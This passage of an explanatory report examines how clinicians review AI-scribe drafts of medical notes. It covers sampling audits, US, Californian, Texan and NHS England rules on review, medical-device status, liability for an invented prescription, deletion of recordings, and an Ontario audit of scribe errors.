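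Sampling does almost nothing to correct errors in the notes outside the sample. If auditors corrected every error in a random 300 of the 10,000 notes in the example, they would fix about 15 errors and leave about 485. Replaying a 15-minute recording for each sampled note would take them 75 hours. The findings can still prevent later errors if the vendor changes the software or the hospital stops using it for a type of visit where it does badly.

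Sampling is especially useful for testing an automated checker. In the example, the checker leaves 8,650 notes unflagged, and 100 of them have a serious error, a rate of about 1.2%. The hospital would never learn this from the flagged notes. A random sample of 300 unflagged notes would contain three or four of the errors on average and would have only about a 3% chance of containing none.

### Doctors who still read everything

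Selective review saves time only if clinicians are willing to leave some text unread. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which clinicians were unwilling to do this. The software drafted reports for patients with chronic diseases from their medication lists, home measurements and conversations. It placed charts of the data next to the text so a physician could check each section quickly. It also labelled cases as urgent, needing attention or stable, and moved a case to urgent if the patient had missed an essential check, such as a daily blood pressure reading.

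Three physicians reviewed draft reports for 24 cases and changed about 8.3% of the content. They reported one minor concern and no safety-critical problems. But they rated the time saved at 4.79 out of 10, where 5 meant no difference from writing the report themselves. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox". The physicians were responsible for the reports, so they verified everything, however good the drafts were.

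The pilot offers only weak support for that explanation. It was very small, relied on the physicians' impressions of time, and didn't compare them with physicians who had less responsibility. The researchers also planted no errors, so they don't know how many a full reading would have caught. In the portal experiment, 35% to 45% of physicians sent each faulty reply unedited. A sense of responsibility may make some physicians read every line, but it evidently doesn't ensure that all do.

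The Swedish health-care provider that Sanmark and colleagues studied also relies on software controls. It has a mandatory review period before transfer, managers can see edit rates, and the software restricts large blocks of unreviewed text. Monthly audits check for fabrications and omissions.

The study measured editing time and clinicians' experience rather than errors, so it doesn't show whether any of these controls work. A waiting period stops clinicians from signing a note instantly, but they can answer messages during it instead of reading the note. Monitoring edit rates could identify clinicians who never change anything, but those who know their managers are watching could make pointless edits.

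Official guidance would also make it hard for clinicians to skip reviewing unflagged notes. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI scribes, found that these documents treat the clinician's verification as the central safeguard. But a hospital can still have clinicians review every note and use the flags to decide which notes to also send to a specialist, along with the recording.

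The table applies this to the 10,000 notes with 500 serious errors. It assumes that the clinician reads every note and catches 60% of the errors that reach her, and that the specialist removes 91%, as the transcriptionists did with dictation, and spends 15 minutes on each check. The last row uses the single prompt's rates for omissions in commercial notes, measured after the researchers reset its threshold, and assumes that these rates hold for all serious errors.

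| Specialist check | Specialist hours | Serious errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| Every note | 2,500 | 18 |
| Notes flagged by the checker in the example | 338 | 54 |
| Notes flagged by the single prompt | 164 | 141 |

On these assumptions, checking every note takes almost 14 specialist hours for each additional error prevented. Using either checker reduces this to between two and three hours. Even a checker that misses two-thirds of the errors is useful here, because the clinician still reads the notes it passes.

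That advantage depends on her still reading the unflagged notes carefully. In the prescribing experiment, people overlooked errors that the software had not flagged, and a clinician might treat an unflagged note as already checked. With the single prompt, the benefit would disappear if her catch rate on unflagged notes fell from 60% to about 43%. A hospital that introduces flags therefore needs to audit unflagged signed notes.

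## Laws, incidents and liability: who answers for the text

A hospital that wanted to leave unflagged notes unread would have to consider the law as well as the error rate. US federal rules require a person to authenticate every entry in a hospital patient's record, and NHS England expects clinicians to check every note that an AI scribe produces. Rules like these mostly specify who must approve the text. They are much vaguer about what counts as a review, and few give anyone a way to check whether one took place.

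### What a signature means in a US hospital

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, must meet federal conditions, including one on medical records. The July 2021 text in eCFR's *Condition of participation* requires whoever provided or evaluated a service to authenticate the entry about it, on paper or electronically. The entry must also be legible, complete, dated and timed.

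The rule treats a note the same whether a doctor typed it or a transcriptionist or language model drafted it. A signature identifies the person who is responsible for the entry, but doesn't certify that she spent any particular time on it or compared it with anything. The same rule requires the hospital to keep accurately written records, so an invented prescription in a signed note could count against both the doctor and the hospital. The rule also requires prompt completion, but the outer limit is 30 days after discharge, by which time a doctor may remember very little of a conversation.

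CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, rules out auto-authentication in its guidance for hospital inspectors. The term means that a physician authenticates an entry she cannot review, for example because nobody has transcribed it yet. This covers a doctor who approves dictation in advance, but not one who opens an AI draft and signs it without reading it, because she could have read it. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) lists dozens of changes to the guidance, but none to the part on authenticating entries.

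Inspectors check a sample of records to see whether entries are legible, complete, dated and properly authenticated. A note with an invented prescription can pass all of these checks, because an inspector who has only the record can't tell that nobody mentioned the drug.

### Who must read, and who would notice if they didn't

Other rules cover messages, translations and AI scribes in particular.

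| Text | Who must review it | What counts as review | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in US hospital records | The person responsible for the service | Authenticating the entry | Inspectors, on a sample of records |
| AI messages to patients in California | Any licensed or certified provider, or else the message needs a disclaimer | Reading and reviewing, with no further test | Medical boards, where a physician breaks the rule |
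| AI-created records in Texas, where a practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | The practitioner | Review that meets the Texas Medical Board's record standards | State agencies, after a credible allegation |
| Machine translations of critical text in US health care | A qualified human translator | Review of the translation | Federal civil rights officials, when they evaluate compliance |
| AI scribe notes in the English NHS | The clinician who used the scribe | Checking every note in time for a meaningful review, and correcting it before it enters the record | Mainly the clinician's own organisation |

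**California** rewards review but does not require it. *California AB 3030* (California Legislature, 2024) requires AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information to carry a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human. The law as enacted, *Section § 1339.75* of the California Health and Safety Code, waives both requirements if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, even if that provider is not the patient's own doctor. The Medical Board of California (2024) listed this exemption among the amendments lawmakers had made to the bill by August 2024.

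The exemption assumes that a reviewed message is as reliable as one the provider wrote. In the portal experiment, where physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, nearly all the faulty replies would have qualified for the exemption, provided the physicians had read them. The parent whose child had ketoacidosis would have received advice about a stomach bug with no sign that software had written it.

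Enforcement depends largely on complaints. In December 2024 the two boards that oversee California's physicians expected to add a complaints process to their websites but had set no date, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024). But patients have little basis for a complaint, because a message without a disclaimer looks the same whether a physician wrote it, reviewed an AI draft carefully or sent the draft unread.

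**Texas** enacted a narrower law than it first proposed. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's bill covered AI used "for diagnostic or other purposes" and would have required practitioners to make sure that all information from the AI was accurate for that patient before entering it in the record. The final version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, took effect on 1 September 2025 and omits both the words "or other" and the explicit duty to check accuracy before entry. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes if they review all records created with AI in line with the state medical board's standards.

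An AI scribe that only writes up what people said may therefore fall outside the Texas rule. A practitioner who also uses AI to suggest diagnoses might have to review her scribe notes as well, since the condition covers "all records created with artificial intelligence". The state must investigate any credible allegation, a licensing agency may suspend or revoke a licence after three violations, and the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. But an investigation again depends on someone suspecting that a practitioner didn't review a record.

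The translation rule is the only one of the five that requires a specialist. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, current to July 2026) requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical. The federal officials who wrote the rule evidently did not think a doctor who speaks no Vietnamese could take responsibility for a Vietnamese discharge sheet by signing it.

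The translator can compare the translation with the original text, much as a documentation specialist can refer to the recording. But she checks only that the two texts match. If the English draft tells a patient to take a drug nobody prescribed, a perfect translation repeats the error. The rule therefore guarantees that a specialist checks for translation errors, but not for errors in the original draft.

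**England** describes the review itself in the most demanding terms, though in guidance rather than legislation. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes users of a scribe responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what they add to the record. They have to check the notes every time, and soon enough for the review to be meaningful. NHS England sets no deadline in hours and no minimum reading time.

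It also recommends ending letters with a line stating that an ambient scribe helped write them and that the health or care professional reviewed them and takes responsibility. This English approach is almost the reverse of California's, where patients don't get the notice if someone has reviewed the message.

The organisation that buys the scribe is responsible for most of the checking. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists automation bias as a risk and calls for organisations to audit clinical documentation and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, England's health-care regulator, may look for evidence of staff training and incident reporting. NHS England's national register of scribe suppliers provides limited assurance, since suppliers certify themselves and NHS England does only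 "preliminary completion checks".

### When a scribe counts as a medical device

Medical device law regulates the manufacturer, so it might relieve the clinician of some of the burden. In Britain, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do, as shown in its instructions, labels and advertising. Official statements have become less definite about whether AI scribes qualify.

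Sinclair McAusland explains in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm's briefing, that guidance from April 2025 followed the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, in treating scribes as medical devices if they produce summaries for a medical purpose. According to SSLMCs, which represents family doctors in part of England, NHS England told health services in June 2025 that any scribe that summarises consultations needed at least Class 1 device status, the lowest-risk class. In the third version of its guidance, NHS England states only that certain products "may or may not" meet the definition of a medical device, and refers readers to the MHRA.

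A scribe's classification affects whether anyone outside the hospital learns of an error. A device manufacturer must monitor its product after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator, including those that might have led to serious harm but didn't. Device law doesn't require this of the maker if the scribe counts as an administrative tool, although NHS safety standards for digital products still apply to the scribe. A vendor can therefore influence its reporting duties by how it describes its product.

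The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. A vendor can argue that its scribe only documents decisions the clinician has already made, but that argument is weaker if the next doctor prescribes from the note. In either jurisdiction, regulating the scribe as a device may reduce errors in its drafts but does not ensure that anyone reads a given draft.

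### One invented prescription under three arrangements

Suppose the draft for the woman with the painful ankle tells her to start taking aspirin every day, as a draft in the Davis pilot did for another patient. Her doctor never suggested aspirin, and she already takes a blood thinner. A second clinician reads the note and tells her to continue the aspirin, and she later goes to hospital with internal bleeding. To win compensation for negligence, she would generally have to show that someone owed her a duty of care and caused the injury by falling short of a reasonable standard.

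**A specialist and the clinician review the draft.** The specialist has a good chance of catching the aspirin because she can play the recording and hear that nobody mentioned it. The doctor can catch it because it contradicts her plan. If both miss it, the doctor and her employer are still the most obvious targets, since the doctor signed the note. But the specialist usually works for the vendor or one of its contractors, as at Nuance and Augmedix. The patient's lawyer, or the hospital's, could therefore make the familiar claim that the vendor sold a check for accuracy and the specialist did it carelessly.

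When the clinician reviews the note alone, no one else can catch an error before it enters the record, although a second clinician or a pharmacist might catch it later. The claim against the clinician looks much the same as it did when a vendor's specialist also reviewed the note, but the claim against the vendor is harder to make. No vendor employee handled the note, so a lawyer would have to show that the software was defective or that the vendor misdescribed it. That may take expert evidence on how often the product makes such errors, and the vendor holds most of that information. By removing the specialist, vendors probably reduced their legal exposure for individual notes as well as their costs.

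**Nobody reads it.** A US hospital could not properly put unread text in the record, because the entry would lack authentication. Unread text could still reach the patient in an automatic message after the visit, which California law allows if the message includes the disclaimer and contact instructions. Only the woman or her pharmacist could then catch the error in time. Because no clinician signed the message, the hospital that chose to send it unread would most likely have to answer for it, perhaps followed by the vendor. The hospital might argue that the disclaimer had warned her. She could reply that she had every reason to follow specific instructions from her own clinic.

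Patients in England may find it simpler to claim, because they would not have to work out first whether the doctor or the software was at fault. NHS England says that NHS trusts, which run hospitals, and primary care providers have a duty of care that they cannot delegate. A claim may default to the trust if nobody can establish who else is liable, or if the supplier has too little insurance or doesn't accept full responsibility. The trust can then pursue the supplier.

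That protection doesn't cover every clinician. According to SSLMCs, the June 2025 notice made the organisation or the individual clinician liable for using a scribe that fails NHS standards. A doctor who drafts notes with an unapproved phone app might therefore be personally liable. Professional discipline is also separate from compensation, so even if a hospital pays the whole claim, a medical board or council can still ask why the doctor signed the note.

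### What the contract adds

How much a vendor pays depends heavily on its contract with the hospital, which the patient never sees. The vendor will want the contract to cap its liability and require clinicians to verify all output, while the hospital will want the vendor to cover losses from faulty drafts. DeepScribe has said publicly that the vendor bears hardly any responsibility for a missed error, and a vendor might start negotiating from that position.

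NHS England advises organisations to involve their lawyers before buying an AI scribe and to set out each party's liability in the contract. It also says that customising the product can affect who is responsible. If a hospital writes its own note template with a "medications started" section, and the software fills the empty section with aspirin, the vendor could blame the template. The hospital would reply that the software should have left the section blank.

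Contracts can also require evidence of safety, but that evidence does not always cover the text itself. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, told the provincial auditor that all its current AI scribe contracts require an annual SOC 2 Type 2 report. For this report, an outside auditor examines controls such as those protecting a company's data. A vendor with excellent security could pass even if its scribe regularly invented prescriptions.

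### Should the signer take the blame?

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that the clinician who signs the note is best placed to prevent errors. She made the treatment decisions, sees the note before anyone relies on it, and can refuse to sign, while the vendor never met the patient. If signing had no consequences, clinicians would have less reason to read drafts. In the small chronic-disease pilot, physicians verified everything because they were responsible for it, which suggests that accountability can motivate review.

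The aspirin error fits this argument well, since the doctor only has to notice that the plan isn't hers. The argument is much weaker for details she heard only in passing, such as an allergy or which relative had a stroke.

Critics answer that a duty to check is fair only if people can perform it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, this one protects the system and its makers. Other writers warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing legal responsibility for errors that began with an AI. The Mayo Clinic researchers who called for shared responsibility made a similar objection.

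The portal experiment supports the critics. If most physicians miss an error, one physician's miss does not by itself show unusual carelessness. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable clinician would have done, and a lawyer could use the results to argue that most reasonable clinicians would have missed the error too. But a court could decide that the whole profession reads drafts too quickly, or that anyone who signs a prescription for a drug she never chose clearly failed to read it.

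Blaming the signer also weakens the vendor's incentive to reduce errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 notes with 500 serious errors, 333 errors remain if clinicians catch one-third. If the vendor cuts the number of errors in its drafts by a tenth, 300 remain after review. Clinicians can achieve the same result by raising their catch rate from 33% to 40%. If that takes one extra minute per note, they spend 167 more hours on every 10,000 notes, while the vendor has to improve its software only once. But if the clinician is liable for every error that gets through, the vendor gains from the improvement only when customers notice it.

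Making the vendor pay for every error would create the opposite problem. The vendor can't know that a doctor said "left" while examining the right ankle, and a clinician who expected the vendor to pay might stop checking her own plans. Vendors would also raise prices to cover claims they could not prevent.

The hospital bears more responsibility than either side of the argument usually allows. It chooses the product, decides how many patients a clinician sees and how much time she has to review their notes, and can pay for audits or a specialist check. A clinician who has two minutes per note usually did not choose that limit. If the hospital were liable first, with the right to recover money from a vendor whose product was defective, the cost would fall on the organisation that can change most of these conditions. The English approach comes close to this for compensation, although under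 the guidance the individual user is still accountable for accuracy.

### The evidence disappears after signature

To settle any of these arguments, someone has to establish what happened at the visit. NHS England allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The suggested explanation for patients includes a promise to delete the recording after the clinician has checked the notes.

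There are good reasons not to keep recordings. They capture intimate details, sometimes about relatives who never agreed to be recorded, and any stored copy can leak. Patients may also speak more freely if they know the recording won't be kept.

But deleting the record of the conversation when the clinician approves the note removes the best evidence of any error. In the aspirin case, only the note signed by the doctor survives, so nobody can show whether the software invented the instruction, misheard another word, or correctly recorded something the doctor said and forgot. If the hospital also discards the original draft, it can't show whether the software or the doctor wrote the instruction.

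Patients have a right to copies of recordings and transcripts that still exist, and the organisation should pause deletion when it receives a request. This right will rarely help patients like the woman with the bleed, who would have had to ask before the doctor signed the note, when she had no reason to suspect a mistake.

In the United States, hospitals must keep medical records for at least five years. The inspectors' guidance counts audio recordings as "medical records", according to a copy published by SafetyCulture, a company that makes inspection checklists. It is unclear whether this includes a recording made only for software to draft a note. A hospital could call it part of the record, or a temporary working file like a transcriptionist's tape.

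A hospital that wants to learn from errors could keep a random sample of recordings, which NHS England's exception for safety monitoring appears to allow. Keeping 300 recordings from 10,000 visits would support an audit, but the hospital would have only a 3% chance of still having the recording for any one disputed note. To settle disputes, it would have to keep every recording for a fixed period, perhaps several months, and accept the greater privacy risk. Keeping the unedited draft alongside the signed note takes very little storage, adds less private information, and would at least show whether the AI or the clinician introduced an error.

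### What audits and courts have established

An official audit in Canada documented errors that government-approved scribes made in tests, though not in patients' records. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how Supply Ontario selected 20 vendors whose scribes doctors could buy. The agency's evaluators found incorrect, invented or incomplete information in test notes from most of the vendors, but the agency approved them anyway. Nine of the 20 systems invented information or suggested treatments that nobody had discussed, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* (2026). Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* also mentions wrongly recorded prescriptions and missed mental-health details.

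Some physicians objected that the tests ignored physicians' review of the drafts. The objection is fair, because the evaluators measured the error rate in drafts, not the share of signed notes that were wrong. But Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* reports that Ontario's doctors had also received assurances that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions. A doctor who believes the government has tested a product has one more reason to trust its drafts. The government could assume that doctors would catch the kinds of errors its evaluators had seen.

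The auditor recommended that scribe software require users to attest that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed to explore whether future purchases could include this requirement. It rejected a recommendation to give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight when scoring vendors, but agreed to set minimum scores.

An attestation would give clinicians a moment to think and make it harder to sign by accident. Like a signature, it would not show that they had read the note. In the portal experiment, a physician who sent a wrong reply would presumably have ticked the box too. If the hospital deletes the recording and keeps the attestation, the surviving evidence is even more one-sided, because the clinician has now declared twice that the note was right.

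The Ontario findings prove that errors occurred in tests, but the harm those errors might cause is a prediction. The severity ratings in the Davis pilot and the 2026 audit of three scribes are also predictions of harm. Doctors' accounts of invented allergies and forgotten conversations come from real clinics, but they are anecdotes, and nobody followed those patients to find out whether they were harmed. No court or regulator appears to have publicly traced a patient's injury to an AI scribe's error in a signed note.

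No court appears to have ruled on who is liable for such an error either. NHS England describes liability for AI products as "complex and largely uncharted, with limited case law". The lack of rulings is only weak evidence that signed errors are harmless. An injured patient would have to discover that the note was wrong, connect it to her injury and suspect the software, usually without a recording. Fully automated scribes have been on sale only since 2023, and medical negligence cases often take years. Many settle privately, which can compensate the patient but leaves other clinicians, hospitals and vendors without a ruling on who is liable.
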